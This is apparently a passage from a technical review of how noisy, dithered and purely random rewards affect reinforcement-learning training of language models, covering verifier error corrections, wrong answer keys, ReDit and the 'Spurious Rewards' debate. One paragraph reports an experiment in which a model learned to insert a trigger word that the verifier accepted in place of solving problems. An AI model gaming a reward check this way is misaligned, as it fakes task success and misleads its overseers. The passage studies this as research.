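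The gains therefore probably come from the different treatment of advantages, not from removing bias. The synthetic-noise experiment by Cai and colleagues compares an untrained model, training on clean marks, training on noisy marks, and the two corrections. Also training on uncorrected marks in the pipeline without division by the standard deviation would separate the two explanations. Their test of wrong estimates fits the baseline explanation. With a true false-negative rate of 20%, the forward method scored about the same for estimates between 10% and 30%. The backward method did worse when the rates were overestimated. The formula alone doesn't explain this, but the larger advantages may have upset the balance with the KL penalty.

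### Results with synthetic and real errors

Cai and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems and tested them on six benchmarks. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, both corrections brought average accuracy close to the level achieved by training on error-free marks.

In a harder test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the false-negative rate was 5% for answers in a standard format and 45% for others, and the false-positive rate was 20% for both. Average accuracy was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training on the uncorrected noisy rewards, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

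Bias can't easily explain why uncorrected training made the model worse, since $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format. It also can't easily explain why Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions used to check general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training on noisy marks. With the two corrections, the score stayed at 73.8% and 74.2%. The noisy runs were evidently unstable. Normalisation could contribute, because at a false-positive rate of 20% it turns 83% of the groups with eight wrong answers into updates, most of them with large advantages. It can't be the whole explanation, because Rad and colleagues used the same normalisation and group size with 70% false positives, and their model still improved.

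The gains are smaller with a real checker's errors. The table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks. "Appeals" means that TinyV's verdict replaces the checker's on the answers TinyV reviews.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
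| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. With eight attempts per problem, the full method did better for two models and slightly worse for the other two. Appeals alone lowered accuracy for three of the four models, although they should have repaired some false negatives. TinyV may have accepted wrong answers, or the differences may be partly chance. The improvement came with the forward weights, which also changed how the program computes advantages.

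El Mansouri and colleagues report similar gains of up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code from their own correction, which uses estimated error rates for existing reward models. In their synthetic tests, Llama-3.2-1B did better when trained on corrected noisy rewards than on clean ones. Removing bias can at best match the result from clean rewards, so their correction must also have another effect, which they suggest is regularisation.

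### Wrong answer keys

All these corrections assume that errors vary from answer to answer. A wrong answer key instead produces fixed noise, because the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts the same wrong answer every time the question comes up.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examines a claim by Shao and colleagues that training on entirely wrong answer keys comes within 5% of clean training on MATH-500. The keys were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model being trained, that had been marked wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had treated equal expressions as different.

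They therefore cleaned the data. GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each problem, and a symbolic checker and a second language model removed any "wrong" key that matched one. This excluded 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems. In a final manual check of 100 examples, they found no errors by the second model.

They then trained the same model using GRPO with groups of 16. With only wrong keys, accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with clean keys on MATH-500, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the competition problem sets AIME and AMC. The average drop in accuracy across the benchmarks grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

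The mislabelled keys may explain only part of the difference from the earlier claim. If accuracy falls in proportion to the share of wrong keys, making the last 16.4% wrong should lower it by about 1.6 points, but the gap on MATH-500 grew from under 5 points to 9. Either the last few correct keys matter more than the others, or the two experiments differed in some other way.

"Destructive" is also a strong word for these results. On first attempts, the model trained on wrong answer keys did better than the untrained model but no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so most of the gain probably came from learning the format. With several attempts per problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Zhu and Kang attribute this to training that rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than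 with clean keys, and its answers became less varied.

Changing the algorithm hardly helped. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half of the keys wrong, including one that omits the division by the standard deviation and one that applies the forward correction with the true error rates. None gained more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. This is expected, because no constant false-negative rate describes a verifier that is always right on some questions and always wrong on others.

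Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The forward correction brought no consistent gain on these data either.

### Why estimates of tolerance differ

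Lv and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion than Zhu and Kang. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed all the marks on a random share of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02% when the marks on 40% of questions were reversed, and to 75.85% without noise. With 50% reversed, the model learned nothing, as expected at $J = 0$.

Reversing a question's marks rewards all its wrong answers equally, so it doesn't teach any particular mistake. It weakens the training signal for correct reasoning, but the other 60% of questions still provide that signal. An incorrect answer key, by contrast, rewards only one wrong answer, which in Zhu and Kang's data was one the model already favoured.

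However, the papers' measured losses differ less than their conclusions. Reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, and making half of the answer keys wrong lowered it by a little over 3. The most alarming figure in Zhu and Kang's study comes from data with no correct keys, so there were no reliable questions to outweigh the unreliable ones.

Tolerance of noise also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, even though $J$ was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi note that of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence for high tolerance may not apply to other models.

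The worst outcomes occur when the model can cause a false positive itself. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the model learned to write the word instead of solving the problem. With the opening word "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The verifier's overall error rate can be low at first, but it rises as the policy learns to use the trigger. When a trigger worked only half the time, its average advantage was too low for the model to learn to exploit it.

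## Dithered and purely random rewards in language-model training

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) deliberately add zero-mean noise to accurate rewards. They report that a language model trained this way matches ordinary GRPO in about a tenth of the training steps.

ReDit, short for reward dithering, changes one step of GRPO. After the verifier scores a group of answers, ReDit adds independent random noise to each score and computes the advantages from the noisy scores. In the main experiments, the noise was either uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 or normal with the same standard deviation, about 0.029. A correct answer still gets a reward close to 1, and a wrong one gets a reward close to 0.

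Wei and colleagues argue that binary right-or-wrong rewards make gradients unstable. If nearly all the answers in a batch get the same reward, the gradient nearly vanishes and the model learns almost nothing. If a few answers then change from wrong to right, they get large advantages and the gradient jumps. They saw both effects when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and adding noise to the rewards made the gradients much steadier.

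### Faster training and slightly higher scores

The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, or its image-reading version for Geometry3K, whose problems include diagrams.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84.91 | 39 | 40.43 |
| GRPO | 89.07 | 48.01 | 43.10 |
| GRPO, normal noise | 90.76 | 52.55 | 44.67 |
| GRPO, uniform noise | 90.46 | 51.96 | 44.36 |

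Normal noise raised the final scores by 1.7, 4.5 and 1.6 points. The larger claim is that noise speeds up training. Models trained with noise did better after 1,000 steps than models trained with plain GRPO did after 9,000. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K with four models from the Llama and Mistral families. Noise also raised GSM8K scores by 1.6 to 1.8 points with three other training algorithms.

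The final gains on GSM8K are small for a test of 1,319 questions. If we treat the two runs as independent, a difference of 1.7 points is about 1.4 standard errors. But the gains all go in the same direction, and chance probably doesn't explain such a large difference in speed.

### Tied groups get full-size random updates

Suppose all eight answers in a group get the same mark $r$, so that plain GRPO would ignore the group. With noise, the advantages are

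$$A_i = \frac{(r+\varepsilon_i) - (r+\bar\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{std}(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_8)} = \frac{\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon}{\operatorname{std}(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_8)},$$

where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average error in the group. The mark cancels, and so does the size of the noise, because doubling every error doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The squared advantages average 1, exactly as they do in a group with right and wrong answers. The update is therefore random but full-sized, however small the noise. (Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the noise must be large compared with that constant.)

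In a mixed group, the same noise hardly matters. If two of eight answers are correct, the noise raises the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.433 to 0.434 and shifts each advantage by only about 0.07. ReDit therefore affects GRPO almost entirely through tied groups, which become more common as the model improves. If the model solves a question 95% of the time, all eight answers are correct in 66% of groups.

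This explains why the gradient no longer vanishes, but not why the model learns faster. The rewards in a tied group contain no information about which answers are better, and adding random noise produces a large gradient without adding that information. The noise also barely shrinks large advantages, so it can't prevent jumps in the way Wei and colleagues suggest. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 without noise and about 2.64 with it.

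They also suggest that noise encourages exploration by giving varied rewards to answers that only partly meet the verifier's criteria. But the errors are independent of the answers, so a nearly correct solution is no more likely than a nonsensical one to get a positive error. Any exploration must come from random changes in the policy, like the drift that may have helped Ma and colleagues' robots.

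Some of the ReDit experiments fit the idea that tied groups are responsible. When Wei and colleagues replaced the discrete rewards with continuous scores from a reward model, adding noise made no visible difference. They conclude that noise helps by smoothing discrete rewards, but continuous scores also almost never tie, so the result fits both explanations.

Other experiments don't fit the explanation that only tied groups matter. Errors of up to 0.01 brought little improvement, although by that explanation they should help as much as errors of up to 0.05. Errors on the scale of 0.5 made results worse, which is less surprising because they are large enough to disturb mixed groups. Noise also added 1.6 points to Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in a tied group are only about 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a correct answer when two of eight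 are correct.

It is also hard to explain why ReDit clearly outperformed dynamic sampling, which also remedies vanishing gradients, by replacing tied groups with mixed ones. If a shortage of useful updates were the whole problem, dynamic sampling should do at least as well as ReDit. Adding noise only to tied groups in one run and only to mixed groups in another would show which groups the benefit comes from.

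### Which variance speeds up learning

Wei and colleagues base their theory on two theorems by Razin and colleagues (2025). The first implies that learning is slow when reward variance is low. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward across the policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts.

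The policy gradient shows why. Let $m(y)$ be the average reward of answer $y$ and $J$ the policy's expected reward. Then

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(m(y)-J)\,u_y\big], \qquad \lVert\nabla J\rVert \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_y[m(y)]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert u_y\rVert^2},$$

where $u_y$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability. If all the likely answers have nearly the same average reward, the gradient is small, and the policy changes slowly.

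ReDit's theory replaces $V$ in this bound with $V+\sigma^2$, on the grounds that noise of variance $\sigma^2$ raises the variance of the reward. The total variance does rise, but it has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde r) = \operatorname{Var}_y[m(y)] + \sigma^2.$$

Only the first part measures differences between answers, and resampled zero-mean noise leaves it unchanged. Wei and colleagues themselves prove that the noise doesn't change the expected gradient, so exact gradient ascent would take equally long with or without it.

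The added variance would also be too small to explain a tenfold speed-up. If $V$ is 0.05, errors with a standard deviation of 0.029 raise it by about 0.0008, which reduces the lower bound on training time by about 0.5%. A smaller lower bound also doesn't guarantee faster training.

Fixed noise would increase the variance in reward between answers, because each answer would keep its own error. The policy could then learn faster, but it would partly learn to favour answers whose errors happen to be positive, so the observed reward would rise more than the true reward.

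Under the second theorem, a perfectly accurate reward can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while a less accurate one can improve it within a time that depends only on how likely a good answer is at the start. In the earlier bandit with rewards of 1, 0.9 and many zeros, for example, the policy can spend a long time on the second-best action, and a reward that wrongly scored that action as 0 would prevent this. That error is fixed and applies to one particular action. ReDit's noise leaves the second-best action worth 0.9 on average, so the theorem is no reason to expect the noise to help.

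### Training on coin flips

When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, only the noise that ReDit adds makes their rewards differ. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models using only random rewards. Each answer got a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, whatever it contained. They used GRPO with groups of 16 and no KL penalty, and trained for 300 steps on maths problems.

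Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which its developers had already trained heavily on mathematics, scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training. The table shows its gain with each of five kinds of reward.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
| the model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip | 21.4 |
| any answer in a box | 13.8 |

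The score also eventually rose by 15 to 20 points when the reward probability was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 instead of 0.5. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups contain any reward, so nearly all groups have no effect. With a probability of 0, nothing changed, as expected.

Random rewards raised scores on the AIME 2024 competition problems by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised them by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other kinds of reward changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

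The effect of random rewards depended on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also gained from them, but more slowly. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every kind of reward except random ones. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models stayed roughly level or got worse with random rewards.

### The average update is zero

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages in a group always add up to zero. If the rewards are independent coin flips, every answer has the same expected advantage, which must then be zero. Any benefit from random rewards therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being correct, because most of the penalised answers are then correct too.

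The rewards are also independent of the answers. The average contribution of an answer to the update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\,u_i] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}[u_i] = 0.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't affect this argument, because the standard deviation depends only on the coin flips. So an unclipped update has no preferred direction, at least to first order in the learning rate.

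The argument applies to the first update on each batch of answers. Shao and colleagues generated 1,024 answers per batch and used 128 per update, which makes eight updates per batch. After the first update, the coin-flip rewards have changed the policy, so clipping can take effect.

### How clipping can favour likely answers

GRPO's clipping depends on $w$, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. It removes updates that would raise the token's probability once $w$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, and updates that would lower it once $w$ is below $1-\epsilon$.

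Shao and colleagues average this over random advantages and obtain

$$\text{average gradient} = \begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla w & \text{if } w < 1-\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le w \le 1+\epsilon,\\ -\mu\,\nabla w & \text{if } w > 1+\epsilon,\end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the advantage with negative values counted as 0. On average, then, clipping pulls a probability back when it leaves the permitted range. Their derivation treats the advantage as independent of $w$, which is not quite true after the first update, since positive advantages are what raise $w$. The direction of the effect is still right, because only pushes back towards the range remain outside it.

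The effect of clipping depends on a token's probability. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only limit decreases. A token with probability 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and a change of just 0.004 in either direction reaches one of them.

The limits are also slightly asymmetric for rare tokens. A token's probability reaches the upper limit when it grows by a factor of 1.2, but reaches the lower one only when it shrinks by a factor of 1.25. Suppose an update multiplies a rare token's probability by 1.22 after a lucky coin flip and divides it by 1.22 after an unlucky one. After the lucky flip, the probability is above the upper limit, so later updates on the same batch can't raise it further. After the unlucky flip, it is at 0.82 of its old value, still above the lower limit, so later updates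 can lower it more. Rare tokens therefore lose a little probability on average, and common ones gain.

To test this, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways. One removed it from the program, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that there was only one update per batch. None of these runs showed a robust improvement over 650 steps. The average probability of the generated tokens rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. But the unclipped runs were erratic, and with other random seeds some improved by chance.

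### Python code that nobody runs

Favouring likely answers raises accuracy only if the likely answers are good ones. Shao and colleagues found an example of this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It solved 60.9% of the problems where it wrote code and 28.0% of the others. During training on random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%.

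This switch can account for only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of code to 95.6% would have brought overall accuracy to about 59%, which is 10 of the 21.4 points gained. The problems on which the model switched may also have been harder than average. Shao and colleagues attribute 58% of the improvement, averaged over several kinds of reward, to problems where the model switched from plain language to code.

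Direct interventions support the link. Making the model begin every answer with a sentence announcing a solution in Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. OLMo2-7B-SFT already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it solved only 21% of problems that way, compared with 40% in plain language, so strengthening that habit would not help.

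However, code isn't the only cause. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the MATH-500 score rose as much as before. They mention writing less repetitively as another habit that training can easily strengthen.

Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the 2025 version of their paper. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they present the clipping bias as their explanation.

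### Other algorithms and other seeds

If clipping creates the effect, random rewards should leave accuracy unchanged under algorithms without clipping. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two algorithms that clip and two, RLOO and REBEL, that do not. RLOO is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other answers as the baseline. REBEL fits the change in the log-probabilities of two answers to the difference between their rewards. Under both RLOO and REBEL, accuracy stayed flat with random rewards and changed with correct ones.

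PPO and GRPO, which use clipping, changed accuracy considerably in either direction. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. This conflicts with Shao and colleagues' consistent gains at four different reward probabilities. If gains and losses were equally likely, four gains out of four would occur only about 6% of the time.

Oertell and colleagues also built a bandit with two equally good arms. GRPO came to favour whichever arm the initial policy preferred, while REINFORCE did not. The bandit involves no language model and no memorised maths problems, so this result supports the claim that GRPO favours likely choices. Oertell and colleagues attribute the bias to heuristics such as clipping and normalisation. But normalisation alone can't bias the first update on random rewards, so clipping is the more likely cause.

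A bias towards likely choices does not necessarily raise accuracy in every run. If the frequency of a habit such as writing code drifts at random, as the policy did in the earlier bandit with equal means, a run could end with the model almost always or almost never writing code. Its accuracy would then rise or fall a lot, and clipping would only change how likely each outcome is.

### Test questions in the training data

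Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept the clipping argument but think that clipping strengthens memorised solutions instead. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were released after the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed no question exactly and answered 2% correctly.

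The Qwen model had evidently seen many MATH-500 questions before. When given 60% of each question, it scored higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured with the full text. The two groups used different prompts, and Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowers the untrained model's score. They argue that much of the apparent gain from training only restores what the model could already do without the template.

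RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations, was designed to rule out memorization. The experiments used problems with five and ten steps, with 700 for training and 300 for validation at each length. The correct answers often have many decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never reward the model, and the correct reward instead depended on how close the answer was. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed its best of 16 attempts before training. Random rewards led to unstable training with no reliable gain, and rewarding inaccuracy made performance collapse.

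Clipping may explain the difference between the two sets. On MATH-500, the model already gives many tokens of the correct answer a probability of 0.85 or more, so clipping never stops them from rising. On the ten-step problems, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5 and a permitted range of 0.4 to 0.6, so clipping limits increases and decreases about equally.

But RandomCalculation's problems differ from MATH-500's in kind as well as novelty. They are long calculations with exact decimals, where writing code doesn't help much if the model can't run it. Random rewards could fail there even if they strengthen a useful habit of reasoning. A better test would use new problems of the same kind as those in MATH-500. AIME 2025 comes close, and the small gains Shao and colleagues found on it support the memorisation explanation, but it has only 30 questions.

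Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training, using a measure of shared text that runs from 0 to 1. On MATH-500, the overlap was 0.601 after training with random rewards and 0.555 after training with correct ones. They take the higher overlap as a sign that the model was recalling memorized material. But random rewards may change the model less. The overlap was also higher with random rewards on the new arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized.

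*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. Its tests treat questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of the conclusion, because some of those answers could have become correct for another reason, such as a switch to code.

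### Lower entropy, but no clear benefit

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the coin-flip training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same data, learning rate, group size and clipping limit as Shao and colleagues, but got nearly the opposite result. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it.

Clipping applied to about 0.1% of tokens on average in these runs, and never to more than 0.2%. From this rate, Chen and colleagues calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes. They conclude that clipping gives the model no meaningful learning signal.

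The calculation compares the sizes of the two parts of the update, not their averages. With random rewards, the larger part has mean zero, so its sum over $n$ updates grows roughly like $\sqrt n$, whereas a consistent bias grows like $n$. A consistent bias 17 times smaller than the noise would overtake it after about 300 updates, so the calculation can't rule out a cumulative effect. The true bias could be much smaller, though, because 17 is only a lower bound on the ratio and the changes caused by clipping needn't all point the same way.

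They did find that entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are, fell in every run with clipping and rose in the runs without it. This agrees with Shao and colleagues' finding that clipping concentrates the policy on likely tokens. The two groups disagree about whether that concentration raises accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also derive how entropy changes without clipping. The change is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so it does not appear in the first-order argument. For a policy with two choices, entropy falls on average if the more likely choice has a probability below 0.824 and rises if the probability is higher, so unclipped random rewards make an already fairly certain policy less certain. In their experiments, accuracy sometimes rose as entropy rose and sometimes as it fell, so neither change reliably indicates improvement.

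Models outside the Qwen-Math family also gained. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping. At around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, it improved without this collapse. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, also improved at first when trained on random rewards for past AIME problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little on those harder problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved little even on the easier ones.

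Chen and colleagues conclude that leaked test questions can't explain the gains. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because they say both the base model and the teacher of the distilled Llama show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The small Qwen model's failure shows that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain, but not that a gain can occur without it.

### Why stronger models might gain more

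To explain why some models gain and others don't, Chen and colleagues compare random marks with correct ones. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. With correct marks, before division by the standard deviation, the advantages of the correct answers add up to $n(G-n)/G$. They call the amount lost through random marks the damage, and show that it has

$$\text{mean } \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}.$$

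In a group of 16 answers, 8 of them correct, the mean is 4 and the variance is 1. With 14 correct answers, the mean falls to 1.75 and the variance to 0.44. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models therefore suffer less damage and are more likely to improve.

The formulas explain why strong models' accuracy fluctuates less during training, but not why it rises. The average damage equals the total advantage that correct marks would have given the correct answers, so those answers' advantages sum to zero on average for every model. The formulas also give the same values for 14 correct answers as for 2, which implies that a very weak model would be as stable as a strong one.

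### Where the findings conflict

The findings conflict most sharply over clipping. Shao and colleagues saw gains with clipping and no robust gains without it, while Chen and colleagues saw improvement mostly without it. Both groups used the same model and main settings, but their software and prompts may have differed. The model's starting score is very sensitive to the prompt, and Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise it significantly. If a prompt makes the model perform below its ability, many small policy changes could improve the score, and the gain would depend on the prompt as well as the algorithm.

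Random drift would explain why GRPO's results vary by seed in Oertell and colleagues' tests, and why some of Shao and colleagues' unclipped runs improved. It fits Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs less well, because accuracy often rose while the model's answers became more varied rather than more uniform. Many runs with the same prompt, with and without clipping, would show whether random rewards change accuracy on average or only spread out the results.

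In one of their 2026 verifier experiments, Rad and colleagues in effect ran the same kind of test on programming. They set both error rates to 50%, which made the marks coin flips, and the average score of their five Qwen2.5-3B runs barely rose. This fits the report by Shao and colleagues that general-purpose Qwen models gain little from random rewards, although gains and losses in single runs could also have cancelled out.

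The version of *Spurious Rewards* accepted for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML recommends that researchers test new training methods on several model families and include runs with random rewards as a control. ReDit meets the first recommendation, since it also helped Llama and Mistral models. A random-reward control would be especially informative for ReDit, because when all responses in a group receive the same reward, the differences between their rewards after dithering are purely random.
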